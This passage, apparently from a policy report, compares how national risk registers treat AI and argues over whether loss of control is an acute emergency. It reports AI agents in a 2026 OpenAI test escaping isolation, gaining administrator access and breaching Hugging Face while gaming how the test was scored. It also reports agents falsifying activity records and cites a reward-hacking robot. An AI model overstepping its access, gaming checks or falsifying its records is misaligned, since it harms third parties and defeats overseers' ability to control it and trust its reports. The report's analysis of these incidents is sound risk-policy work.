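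*AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns* (Ní Aodha) reports that one purpose of the overview is to guard against "group think". The overview points out that it raised Brexit in 2014 and housing in 2015. A list like this can include a subject long before anyone can score it, so it would be a natural place for an early warning about loss of control over AI.

Ireland splits risks between two documents, much as the UK separates acute from chronic risks, but the Irish split does not depend on the kind of response a risk needs. The overview includes armed conflict, terrorism and extreme weather, which can all require an emergency response, and pandemics appear in both documents. AI's inclusion in the overview therefore does not imply that Irish officials have ruled it out as an emergency.

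Ireland and the UK also classify at least one risk differently. In an answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, the minister responsible listed antimicrobial-resistant infections among the emergencies with the highest probability and impact, while the UK treats antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk. Both views are reasonable, since resistance builds up over decades but an outbreak of a resistant infection can fill hospitals within weeks. The Irish example suggests that a government can list a slow problem as an emergency once it picks a specific event to plan for.

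The emergency assessment also has a new entry on the disruptive use of drones. This is a useful precedent for AI because it gives misuse of a new technology its own entry instead of spreading it across aviation, terrorism and crime. An AI entry that covered only misuse would still leave out AI systems that nobody is directing.

The Irish Times' *Government has not published risk assessment since 2024 despite rising global tensions* (March 2026) reported that the Irish government had decided not to produce a strategic overview for 2025 or 2026. A critic quoted in the article found it hard to understand why the government would neglect a yearly exercise "at a time of such crisis in the world". EU law requires Ireland to renew the emergency assessment, in which AI is hard to find, while the strategic overview, which names AI, seems to be optional.

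The *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre is newer, and updates a 2022 assessment of systemic cyber threats to the state, its critical infrastructure and their supply chains. It is more likely than either national assessment to contain a current Irish view of AI-assisted hacking, though a cyber assessment would have little reason to cover jobs or conspiracy theories.

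### Switzerland's 44 scenarios

The Swiss analysis is the newest of these assessments and the easiest to check for AI, because the government summarises every scenario in a public brochure. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) describes each of the 44 hazards in a line or two and does not mention AI. Its scenarios include a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in an area full of infrastructure and a three-day outage of a major mobile phone provider's network.

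Officials choose the 44 from more than 100 hazards in the *Katalog der Gefährdungen* (2023) by the Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz (the same office under its German name). The *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), the office's full report for specialists, gives the selection rules. An event can qualify if it has already caused a disaster in Switzerland, if it has done great damage abroad and is conceivable in Switzerland, or if it could cause a disaster.

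A serious AI incident would qualify under the last of these rules. The brochure gives a stricter version, in which a hazard must already have caused serious damage somewhere. In practice, the office seems to follow the wider version, since the 44 hazards include a radioactive bomb outside a railway station. The office admits that it has no experience or statistics for such an attack, so a lack of data alone would not keep AI off the list.

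The Swiss report omits some subjects because other agencies deal with them. Espionage, organised crime and the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, are in reports by the intelligence service, the federal police or the government. Swiss officials may well have assessed AI in one of those reports. The Swiss risk report's bibliography includes a 2024 newspaper interview in which Christian Dussey, the director of the intelligence service, named AI among several coming technologies that he said together amounted to "ein Riesenhammer", roughly a massive blow.

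#### AI as a trend

AI does appear in the full report, in a chapter on how the risks may change. Officials write that the combination of AI, robotics and biotechnology offers opportunities but also "erhebliche Risiken" (considerable risks). They say automation can make power grids and other critical infrastructure more resilient, but also increases the danger of system-wide failures and targeted cyber attacks, such as a coordinated attack on energy suppliers.

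The Swiss analysis therefore treats AI as an amplifier of risks. Its reference to system-wide failures is broader than most of what the UK has published in its registers, because a failure can happen without an attacker. But such a failure can be an ordinary technical fault, and the passage does not describe AI acting outside human control.

AI was more prominent in the background research. *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), by the Center for Security Studies at the university ETH Zurich, discusses twelve trends that matter for civil protection, including big data and AI. Officials draw on this series of studies when they select hazards. Yet the 2026 report's chart of how trends will affect nine hazards includes only five trends: climate change, urbanisation, geopolitical polarisation, digitalisation, and unmanned systems and autonomous robotics. Officials may have counted AI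 as part of digitalisation, in which case readers cannot separate its influence from that of other digital changes, such as moving hospital records online.

Brem (2021), discussing the previous Swiss edition, said that the misuse of AI and autonomous systems might create a new hazard as well as worsen existing ones. The new edition, published five years later, added three hazards: rockfall, heavy rain with surface runoff, and gas shortages. All three followed recent events, such as the rockfall that hit the village of Blatten in 2025 and the threat of an energy shortage in the winter of 2022. Recent events influence the UK's list in the same way.

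The Swiss office also dropped a scenario in which a data centre fails completely and loses all its data. Officials thought that cloud services had made the scenario outdated and that it mattered less than other hazards for protecting the population. Five months later, the UK government added two entries on data infrastructure. The two decisions are compatible because the UK entries concern national disruption, a much larger event than the loss of one data centre.

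#### How the Swiss would score an AI scenario

For each hazard, officials outline a considerable, a major and an extreme version, and experts score only the major one. A major event is one of national importance, typically too large for a single canton (a Swiss region) to manage alone. Scoring only this version makes the scenarios milder than some of the UK's. In the Swiss pandemic scenario, 25% of the population catches the disease, compared with half in the UK's. If AI had an entry, experts would probably not score its most extreme forms.

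Between 7 and 20 experts attend each workshop. Each first makes an estimate alone, and the group then discusses the estimates and agrees on a value. The experts measure damage with 12 indicators covering people, the environment, the economy and society. The office converts the damage into Swiss francs, counting each death as 7.4 million francs.

For natural hazards and accidents, the experts also estimate how often the event would happen. The office can then calculate an expected loss per year. For example, a disaster that does 10 billion francs of damage once every 100 years has an expected loss of 100 million francs a year. Pandemics and electricity shortages have by far the highest expected losses.

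The experts judge the plausibility of deliberate acts instead of their likelihood, because experience is limited and threats change quickly. They consider the perpetrators' intent and ability, and whether the scenario is feasible. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* shows these hazards on a separate matrix, with a plausibility index on one axis. Swiss officials would have to decide which matrix suits an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, since it may have no human perpetrator but behave very differently from ordinary faulty equipment.

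The cyberattack scenario shows how AI could change a plausibility score. In it, attackers spend several months systematically targeting public bodies and companies, especially banks and other financial firms. The experts considered individual attacks "highly plausible" but the whole campaign only "somewhat plausible", because combining so many attacks across different sectors would be very complex and nothing pointed to a likely perpetrator.

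AI weakens the first reason, because groups of AI agents can increasingly coordinate many tasks at once. The experts made their judgement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack had one main target and was much simpler than the Swiss scenario, but no human intended it, so it would have been hard to anticipate with a method that starts from a perpetrator's intent.

The office updates the whole analysis every five years, a long interval for a subject like AI, so the next full edition should be for 2030. However, officials say they continually check whether to add hazards, and they can put a new one on the matrix between editions. They also want to study the main drivers of risk more closely, which could give AI a larger place in the analysis even without its own scenario.

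An AI scenario would also need people qualified to score it. Of the 265 experts who contributed to the 2025 analysis, 180 came from government, 68 from the private sector (mostly operators of critical infrastructure), and only 17 from universities, research centres and scientific forums. This mix is well suited to judging the effects of a power failure, but less suited to judging what an advanced AI model might do.

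### The Nordic countries and Germany

Finland's national risk assessment is too old for its treatment of AI to matter much. The Ministry of the Interior published *National risk assessment 2023* (2023) on 14 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. Xinhua's *Russia-Ukraine conflict destabilizes Finland's foreign policy position* (2023) counts 21 threat scenarios and disruptions in it, ranging from armed conflict and hybrid influence activities (hostile acts short of war) to natural disasters and industrial accidents. It is uncertain whether AI appears in any of them. Finland's Security Committee, a government body for preparedness, announced the next edition for 2026, which would be far better evidence.

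The Finnish assessment covers "relatively sudden incidents" that require unusual measures from the authorities or even help from other countries. This scope is close to the UK's definition of an acute risk, so it could include a sudden AI incident but not gradual effects on jobs or public debate.

Denmark has a newer document, the *Nationalt Risikobillede* ("national risk picture"), published by the national agency for societal security, Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed. The latest edition appears to date from 2025. The Danish government created a ministry for societal security and preparedness in August 2024. It is uncertain how the *Nationalt Risikobillede* classifies AI.

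Sweden's most relevant recent document is Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), a set of instructions to the country's signals intelligence agency dated 9 July 2026. The government told the agency to coordinate national work against "AI-drivna cyberhot" (AI-driven cyber threats) through the National Cyber Security Centre, and to analyse the risks, vulnerabilities and dependencies that come with using advanced AI models in cyber security.

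The instructions also make the agency the national contact point for companies that develop advanced AI models. This could be more useful in an emergency than an entry in a register. OpenAI reported the Australian Medicare breach to an address for security tips from the public, whereas a company in the same position in Sweden would know whom to contact. But the Swedish agency's task covers only cyber threats, so companies might still not know where to report an AI incident that left computer systems undamaged.

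Sweden also has *Förmågan inom det civila försvaret 2026*, an open report that its civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, published in May 2026. It assesses how well civil defence could cope, with Russia's war against Ukraine as the background. Because it measures capability and doesn't try to list every danger, it is a poor guide to what Swedish officials think of AI.

Germany has a comparable analysis. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz lists Germany, Sweden, the UK and the Netherlands as countries that have published the results of national risk analyses, though in very different forms. It is unclear whether Germany's analysis or Norway's mentions AI, so the current editions of both are worth checking.

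### What EU members must report

Much of this work has a legal basis in the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, the system through which European countries help one another in disasters. According to the *National risk assessment* from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, the mechanism requires every member state to assess risks at national and local level and, every three years, to send the European Commission a summary of the main points.

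Ireland's Department of Defence, for example, forwarded the 2023 edition of the country's emergency assessment to the Commission to meet the requirement, and the Irish minister expected it to contribute to an overview of the risks the EU may face. The EU also helped pay for the research behind it, according to the Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste publishes results of National Risk Assessment 2023*.

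The duty ensures that governments produce and renew risk assessments, but it does little to make them cover AI. As Finland and Ireland apply it, it leads to documents about emergencies, and governments seem to have considerable freedom in choosing the risks. The Commission would learn about AI from the national summaries only if countries had chosen to include it. Ireland's strategic overview has a separate heading for AI, but Ireland sends the Commission a different document.

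Summaries from separate countries are also a weak basis for assessing cross-border dangers. Suppose a company's AI agent in one member state copies itself to data centres in three others. Each government might see a modest cyber incident on its own territory, and none would necessarily have assessed the whole event.

### The promised EU-wide assessment

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) described EU crisis management as mostly reactive and said that an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects "is missing". A cascading effect is a chain of failures, such as a power cut that shuts down water pumps and then hospitals. The assessment was to include dangers from outside the EU.

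The European Commission lists "an EU comprehensive risks and threats assessment" among the strategy's key actions, along with a crisis dashboard for decision makers and a stronger emergency coordination centre. It also says the strategy covers all types of hazard together. That approach allows AI to be included, even AI systems that act without a human attacker, but does not require it.

In a later progress report on disaster prevention, the European Commission said it planned the assessment for 2026 and expected it to give "a further boost" to efforts to anticipate crises. The Commission also called for better data, research and analytical tools. There is no clear sign that the assessment has appeared, so the EU's official view of AI as a risk of this kind is still unknown.

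The closest substitute is a scientific study that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025 to support the strategy. According to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*, the study examines 47 risks and discusses cross-border risks, emerging risks, and unlikely but highly damaging events. Loss of control over AI could reasonably belong to all three groups. It is unclear whether AI is one of the 47 risks, and the study does not commit the EU to planning for any of them.

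Officials met in March 2026 to review the first year of the strategy. The announcement, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU hosts high-level conference to mark one year of its Preparedness Union*, emphasized wildfires and lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine.

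## How do the United States and Canada treat AI?

The United States does not seem to publish a regular national risk register, but a 2024 US assessment covered AI as a possible global catastrophe, alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The assessment gave no likelihood for an AI catastrophe and found no convincing evidence that AI could take over from people within 30 years. In Canada, a federal foresight unit put "Artificial intelligence runs wild" among its ten most likely and damaging disruptions, but departments do not have to plan for the items on its list. It is uncertain whether AI appears in Canada's National Risk Profile, the federal government's assessment of disaster risks.

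### Assessments without a regular register

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier US government exercise to assess national risks, led by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The exercise examined the most catastrophic natural hazards, technological hazards and hostile acts that the country might face. Each event had a threshold for consequences such as deaths, economic damage or psychological effects. The exercise considered effects on the United States, as a national register would.

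In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to create a National Risk Register. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), the order itself, states that preparedness works best when states, local governments and even individuals manage it. The national security adviser had 240 days to coordinate the register's development, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (2025). The register was therefore due in mid-November 2025, but it is unclear whether the government ever published it.

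The planned register is narrower than the UK's. *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, an article from the National Association of Counties, describes the register's purpose as assessing and quantifying risks to critical infrastructure. The register could therefore include an AI agent that disables a power grid, but probably not a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. Local responsibility also suits floods better than AI, because a county can raise its river banks but can do little about an AI system running in data centres in other states.

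### What Congress asked for in 2022

The most relevant US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. The act had bipartisan support, according to The Honest Broker's commentary on it, *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

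The act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years. The U.S. Code's *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, in the version in force in May 2026, also requires them to work with other officials, including the national security adviser, the secretary of state, and the heads of the energy and health departments. Congress wanted the first report within a year and a new one every ten years.

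After the assessment, the government must add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to each plan that coordinates federal agencies in an emergency. FEMA and its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, must also lead a national exercise to test the strategy and then revise it. On paper, these requirements connect the assessment to emergency planning more firmly than anything the UK has published about its *Chronic risks analysis*.

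Congress itself named most of the hazards: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and sudden and severe climate change. AI comes under a broader item, intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies. The word "accidental" means this item can cover misalignment as well as misuse. The senators who examined the bill seem to have had misuse in mind, since the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* gives the example of AI "being abused".

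### The 2024 assessment

The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre run for it by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. RAND announced the result on 31 October 2024, about ten months after Congress's deadline, in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The researchers reviewed unclassified studies and ran no new experiments. Their findings do not necessarily reflect the department's opinion, so the assessment has less official standing than an entry in the UK register.

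Willis and colleagues took their hazards from the act. They chose AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) from the emerging technologies. They gave AI its own chapter and discussed synthetic biology under pandemics.

They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability, and reduced human capability, which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. Risk assessments don't usually include reduced capability, but it suits AI well because people could lose control over important decisions without anyone dying. The researchers also counted slow harms as catastrophes, such as civilisation gradually collapsing as critical infrastructure comes to depend on AI. The UK would class such a process as chronic and leave it off its matrix.

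The six hazards received very different treatment on likelihood:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "deeply uncertain" | little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Large asteroid, about 3 km across | once in about 10 million years | geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | once in about 15,000 years | clear that eruptions happen, less clear when, where and with what global effects |
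| Nuclear war | published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
| Severe pandemic | no single figure | strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Severe climate change | under 1% for warming above 4°C | good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |

The researchers use "deeply uncertain" to mean that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the future will unfold, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. They gave two reasons for not relying on probabilities in general. The evidence on new risks such as AI is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a panel of experts. They also thought that ranking such different processes by probability would be more misleading than informative.

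Willis and colleagues cited two surveys as evidence of what specialists believe, without adopting either survey's estimate. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity at 5%. A similar survey in 2019 produced a figure of 2%.

Their confidence about the trend was also low. One table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but according to the accompanying text, the uncertainties are too large to determine the change with any confidence. They most likely expected an increase but did not know how large it would be.

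### An amplifier that could also fail by itself

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical force of its own. They compared it to petrol poured on a fire.

The researchers described two ways this could happen. First, malicious people could use AI, for example to design a chemical weapon or a dangerous pathogen. The researchers noted that making the substance would still be a serious obstacle. Second, an AI system could influence something important in a way that nobody intended. For instance, it might wrongly report a nuclear attack and lead a president to retaliate. The researchers considered this much more likely than an AI system launching weapons directly.

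The assessment covers misalignment in more detail than most of the national documents in this comparison. It explains how a developer can reward an AI system for the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, and a person judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to have grabbed the ball and earned the reward. The same problem could be dangerous in a power grid, where operators might see reassuring readings while the system did something else.

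They also wrote that a badly behaved AI system might be hard to shut down, and compared it to computer worms, programs that hide and copy themselves faster than people can delete them. Even so, they concluded there was too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other risks would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years.

### Could AI take over?

Willis and colleagues discussed AI takeover separately, as a future in which a very capable system pursues its own goals and people can no longer resist it. They called its likelihood over 100 years unknowable. They found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years, and described existing accounts of it as philosophical thought exercises.

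This is one of the clearest statements about loss of control in any of these assessments, but it is weakly supported. The two works cited there are an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether language models really gain new abilities suddenly, and neither is mainly about whether people could keep control of an AI system. The researchers warn that low confidence is not the same as low probability, so their statement is better read as a judgement about the evidence in 2024 than as an estimate that takeover is unlikely.

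They also asked how such a system would cause a global catastrophe, and found no clear answer. This objection is reasonable, because a planner can't prepare for "takeover" without knowing whether it means lost electricity, lost communications or something else. But a description can be useful without being complete, as with the UK's generic pandemic scenario.

The gap is most obvious in the recommendations. For each hazard, the researchers considered how to prevent it, interrupt it, limit its effects and recover from it. For AI, they suggested safer design, human oversight, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and they mentioned a pause in development. They listed no ways to limit the effects and marked response and recovery as "not applicable", because they thought there were too many undefined routes to catastrophe. Response and recovery are a large part of FEMA's work,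 so the agency learned little about its role in an AI emergency.

Some of their other suggestions would still help. They recommended measures that work against several hazards at once, such as stronger government capacity and civil defence. This approach resembles the UK's planning for common consequences and does not depend on knowing how an AI disaster would start.

### What the government has done since

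It is unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA have written the strategy or held the exercise that the act requires. There is also no clear sign of an updated assessment. On the ten-year timetable, twice the Swiss interval, the next assessment would be due around 2033.

The 2024 assessment is partly out of date because its examples come mostly from the period of GPT-4 and early ChatGPT, before AI agents could do much without supervision. A new assessment could examine real incidents of agents escaping their limits, such as the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack was nowhere near a takeover.

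### Canada's foresight survey

Canada's best-known official ranking of AI among other dangers appears in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre. The report covers 35 events and circumstances for which the country may need to prepare. According to Futuribles, a French foresight organisation, the centre drew up the list from published research, interviews with experts and policymakers, and workshops with futurists.

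The centre then used a survey to rate each disruption for likelihood, impact and how soon it might occur. Canadian Government Executive (2025), a public administration magazine, reproduces the ten with the highest combined likelihood and impact, with "Artificial Intelligence runs wild" in sixth place. KION, an American television station, reports a time horizon of six years for it, or about 2030 counting from 2024. The top disruption is that people cannot tell what is true, which the centre attributes partly to AI's ability to produce realistic and divisive content. Cyber attacks that disable critical infrastructure are also in the top ten, with a horizon of four years.

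"Runs wild" in the title could mean loss of control, or it could equally describe a technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it while people still direct every system. Other items in the top ten suggest that the centre was thinking broadly. They include "Billionaires run the world" and the collapse of health care systems, which are states of society rather than events with a beginning and an end.

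The survey has little formal standing in emergency planning. Policy Horizons Canada says the survey does not necessarily reflect the views of the government or of participating departments. A high ranking therefore does not make a department responsible for preparing for AI, whereas an entry in the UK register would.

Policy Horizons Canada has since looked at AI more closely. Its *Foresight on AI* (2025) offers ten insights and prompts officials to consider which of their assumptions about AI they should question. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents four scenarios that explore AI's possible capabilities and longer-term risks but, like the UK's foresight scenarios, are not predictions.

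### The National Risk Profile and an internal inventory

Canada's National Risk Profile should matter more to emergency planners because it is about disasters. If it leaves out AI, then Canada, like the UK, covers AI in papers on the long term but not among the emergencies. If it includes AI, it would be useful to know whether it describes a specific incident or only mentions AI as an influence on other hazards.

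Canadian officials had at least considered AI risks privately by May 2023. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) was an internal document from the government's intelligence assessment staff, who consulted academics, companies and allied countries. The inventory, which the government has since released, is a few months older than the UK's unpublished AI Risk Register.

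The intelligence staff expected "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would take governments by surprise. This warning is about how fast AI might improve, and a system can improve suddenly while people remain in control of it. If capabilities arrive in jumps, a register's assessment that a scenario is far-fetched may be out of date by the next review.

Outside government, some Canadians want more specific planning. RAS-NSA (2026), a policy paper from August, argues that Canada should prepare for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It reports that more than thirty members of Parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. It also argues that Canada has more reason to plan because it will not build such a system itself. Australia's experience supports this argument, since the agent that got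 into the Medicare portal belonged to an American company.

### Choosing by severity, or by severity and likelihood

The US act addresses risks that could set back civilisation, however unlikely, while the UK register covers those that could plausibly cause a national emergency within a few years.

The UK and American assessments use very different scales. The UK's top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, while the lowest American category is "millions or fewer". The 840,000 deaths in the UK's pandemic scenario would fall in that lowest category if there were no other deaths. The UK's lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2% over five years. It would include an asteroid impact that happens once in 10 million years, which has a chance of about one in two million over the same period.

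Choosing risks by severity has a clear advantage for AI, because it can be listed without a probability estimate. Willis and colleagues could publish a chapter that examines takeover while calling its likelihood unknowable. A UK risk owner would have to produce a score, and a later section considers whether that is possible. But the American approach does not require anyone to describe a particular incident, and the AI chapter contains no counterpart to the UK's pandemic scenario.

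The US act also leaves out smaller disasters. If an AI agent disabled card payments across a country, the UK could place the event on its matrix, but it would be much too small to count as a global catastrophe under the act. The infrastructure register that Trump ordered would be a better place for it.

Canada's survey combines elements of both approaches. It rates likelihood and impact, as the UK register does, but applies them to broad conditions with no worst-case scenario. This makes AI easy to include, but a high rating is hard to interpret. Two respondents could both rate "runs wild" as likely, with one imagining job losses and the other a system that nobody could switch off.

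## Is advanced AI an acute risk, a chronic risk or both?

No government in this comparison appears to have published an emergency scenario in which AI is the cause. The table lists each government's main documents, where they place AI, and whether they discuss AI systems acting outside human control.

| Country | Main document and date | Place of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | *National Risk Register*, July 2026; *Chronic risks analysis*, July 2025 | chronic risk; amplifier of cyber attacks | apparently in neither; an unpublished AI register has scenarios |
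| Netherlands | government-wide risk analysis, 2022; intelligence services' AI study, December 2024 | amplifier; AI-based cyber attacks are a "dormant threat" | yes, in the 2024 study: chance "very small" |
| Ireland | strategic overview, 2024; emergency assessment, 2023 | own heading in the overview | uncertain |
| Switzerland | national risk analysis, February 2026 | amplifier | no |
| Australia | crisis management framework, September 2025 | absent from the 14 hazards | no |
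| New Zealand | list of nationally significant risks | uncertain | uncertain |
| United States | *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, October 2024 | own chapter, mainly as an amplifier | yes: "no compelling evidence" of takeover within 30 years |
| Canada | *Disruptions on the Horizon*, 2024 | own item in a foresight survey | ambiguous: AI "runs wild" |
| Sweden | instructions on cyber security, July 2026 | amplifier of cyber threats | outside the agency's task |
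| Finland | national risk assessment, February 2023 | uncertain | uncertain |
| Denmark | national risk picture, 2025 | uncertain | uncertain |
| Germany and Norway | national risk analyses | uncertain | uncertain |
| EU | assessment planned for 2026 | no sign of publication | unknown |

Governments whose position is clear mostly treat AI as a long-term problem or as something that makes other emergencies worse. The United States and Canada are partial exceptions, because each has a document that lists AI alongside sudden disasters. But the American document assesses threats to civilisation and the Canadian one is a foresight survey, and neither describes a specific AI incident for planners to prepare for.

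The American assessment and the Dutch intelligence study discuss loss of control most directly. Both are sceptical, and they date from late 2024, before the incidents of 2026. Several rows of the table are uncertain, so there may still be a country with an AI emergency scenario.

### The case for calling AI chronic

Most of the AI harms that concern the UK government have no clear beginning or end. The AI entry in its analysis of chronic risks covers biased decisions, lost jobs, lower income tax revenue, greater inequality and rising energy use. These harms build up over years, so an emergency planner would have no event to respond to. In the same entry, the government links AI to seven other risks, five of which are also chronic, including fraud and disinformation.

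The remedies are also slow. The entry's three examples are the AI Security Institute, a laboratory for AI security research, and a health service unit that brings experts together. Ministers can strengthen these bodies with money and laws, but emergency services cannot fix a problem such as a biased hiring system.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) describes AI as both a chronic and an acute risk, but its examples are of slow harms: a rise in misinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

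Recent emergencies also fit this view. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office listed eight cases from the previous year that had needed a cross-government response through COBR, its crisis coordination centre. They included storms, two terrorist attacks, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, but no AI incident. The list gives only examples, so it may have omitted one.

Another argument is that a separate AI entry might only duplicate existing ones, because AI often causes sudden harm through something the register already covers. If a terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen, the emergency is a biological attack, and the UK already plans for the consequences whatever the cause.

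Officials often separate risks by cause. The 2025 register has separate entries for the loss of gas supplies through physical attack, cyber attack and accidental failure. The UK government similarly distinguishes between deliberate, accidental and natural disruption of satellite services in its 2026 guide. The effects overlap, but the cause can change how likely the event is, who has to act and how long repairs take. By the same reasoning, AI deserves an entry if the response would be different when an AI system is the cause.

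### The case for an emergency entry

Classifying advanced AI as an acute risk would probably change the response, mainly because AI agents work so quickly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. The 30-minute deadline suggests that OpenAI does not regard the danger as purely long-term.

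A government could not act that fast, and usually would not need to. But it might have to warn other likely victims within hours, or find out whose computers the agents were running on.

Responders would also contact different people than they would during an attack by a criminal gang, because an AI developer may be able to switch off its agents at the source. This only works if someone can identify the developer and the developer still has control of the agents. An emergency entry could list what this requires, such as contacts at AI companies and data centres who can be reached at any hour, just as the pandemic entry lists disease surveillance.

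Investigators would need unusual skills too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined records of agents' activity and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The changes were small, but a responder who relied on such records could misjudge what an agent had done.

The UK already treats strikes, a technical failure at a major bank, and the insolvency of companies that supply public services as emergencies. Officials list these because someone in government may have to act suddenly. AI incidents could count as emergencies for the same reason, even though they rarely involve ambulances or fire engines.

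A better objection to an emergency entry is that "AI" is not an event. An entry called "loss of control of AI" would be too vague to help planners, as would one called "bad weather". Officials would have to specify which system had escaped, what it was disrupting and for how long. The case for an emergency entry therefore depends on whether they can write one or two such scenarios.

### Subjects that the UK lists twice

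Officials can classify advanced AI as both an acute and a chronic risk. The UK already treats several subjects as both, with a different kind of entry for each classification. The acute scenarios in this table are examples from the 2025 register.

| Subject | Chronic entry | Acute scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | changes in the nature of terrorism | attacks in public places, attacks on transport, hostage taking |
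| Cyber | changes in the nature of cyber security threats | attacks on health care, transport and telecommunications |
| Animal disease | animal diseases | foot and mouth disease, bird flu, African horse sickness, African swine fever |
| AI | impacts from use and capability of AI | none |

Terrorism shows how the chronic and acute entries fit together. In the chronic entry, the UK government describes a trend. Nine attacks between 2018 and 2023 killed six people, and the security services and police have disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017. Attackers have moved towards knives and cars because explosives and guns are harder to get. Ministers can use this information to decide on laws and budgets, but it is little help to a hospital preparing for an attack, which is what the acute scenarios are for.

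However, climate change and antimicrobial resistance are chronic risks with no acute entries under their own names. The UK lists emergencies such as floods and heatwaves, which would sometimes happen without climate change, and treats climate change as a reason to expect more of them.

Advanced AI could be treated as an acute risk, like terrorism, or a chronic one, like climate change. The comparison with climate change works well for misuse, because AI makes existing threats worse. Criminals were attacking hospitals' computers long before they had AI, for example, and AI makes those attacks easier. The comparison works much less well for an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, because the event would not happen without the AI system. This suggests that the UK could keep misuse in the cyber and biological entries and still need an acute scenario for misalignment or loss of control.

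### What happened to Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these views because it is unusually well documented. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published separate findings. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them for the assessment but could remove non-public information from their report.

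OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The main events were as follows:

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** security staff investigated an alert and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
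- **5 July:** the company opened a security incident after agents had disabled an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, where agents had gained administrator access to a research system.
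- **20 July:** the company connected this activity to the breach, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents.
- **21 July:** OpenAI made its involvement public.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some internal data. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

Nobody told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and the agents looked for other ways to get a passing mark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves an intent to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to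 break things".

### Does it count as an acute risk?

The attack had one main target and lasted about three days, so it was time-bound, as the UK's definition of an acute risk requires.

Whether the Hugging Face breach was a discrete event depends on when one considers it to have begun. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On that view, the July breach was the end of a problem that had been growing since May. But many emergencies build up slowly, and the UK lists river flooding as an acute risk even though a flood may follow weeks of rain.

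The need for an emergency response is harder to judge because OpenAI did not detect the activity on its own network until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so the attack may have ended without anyone deciding to stop it.

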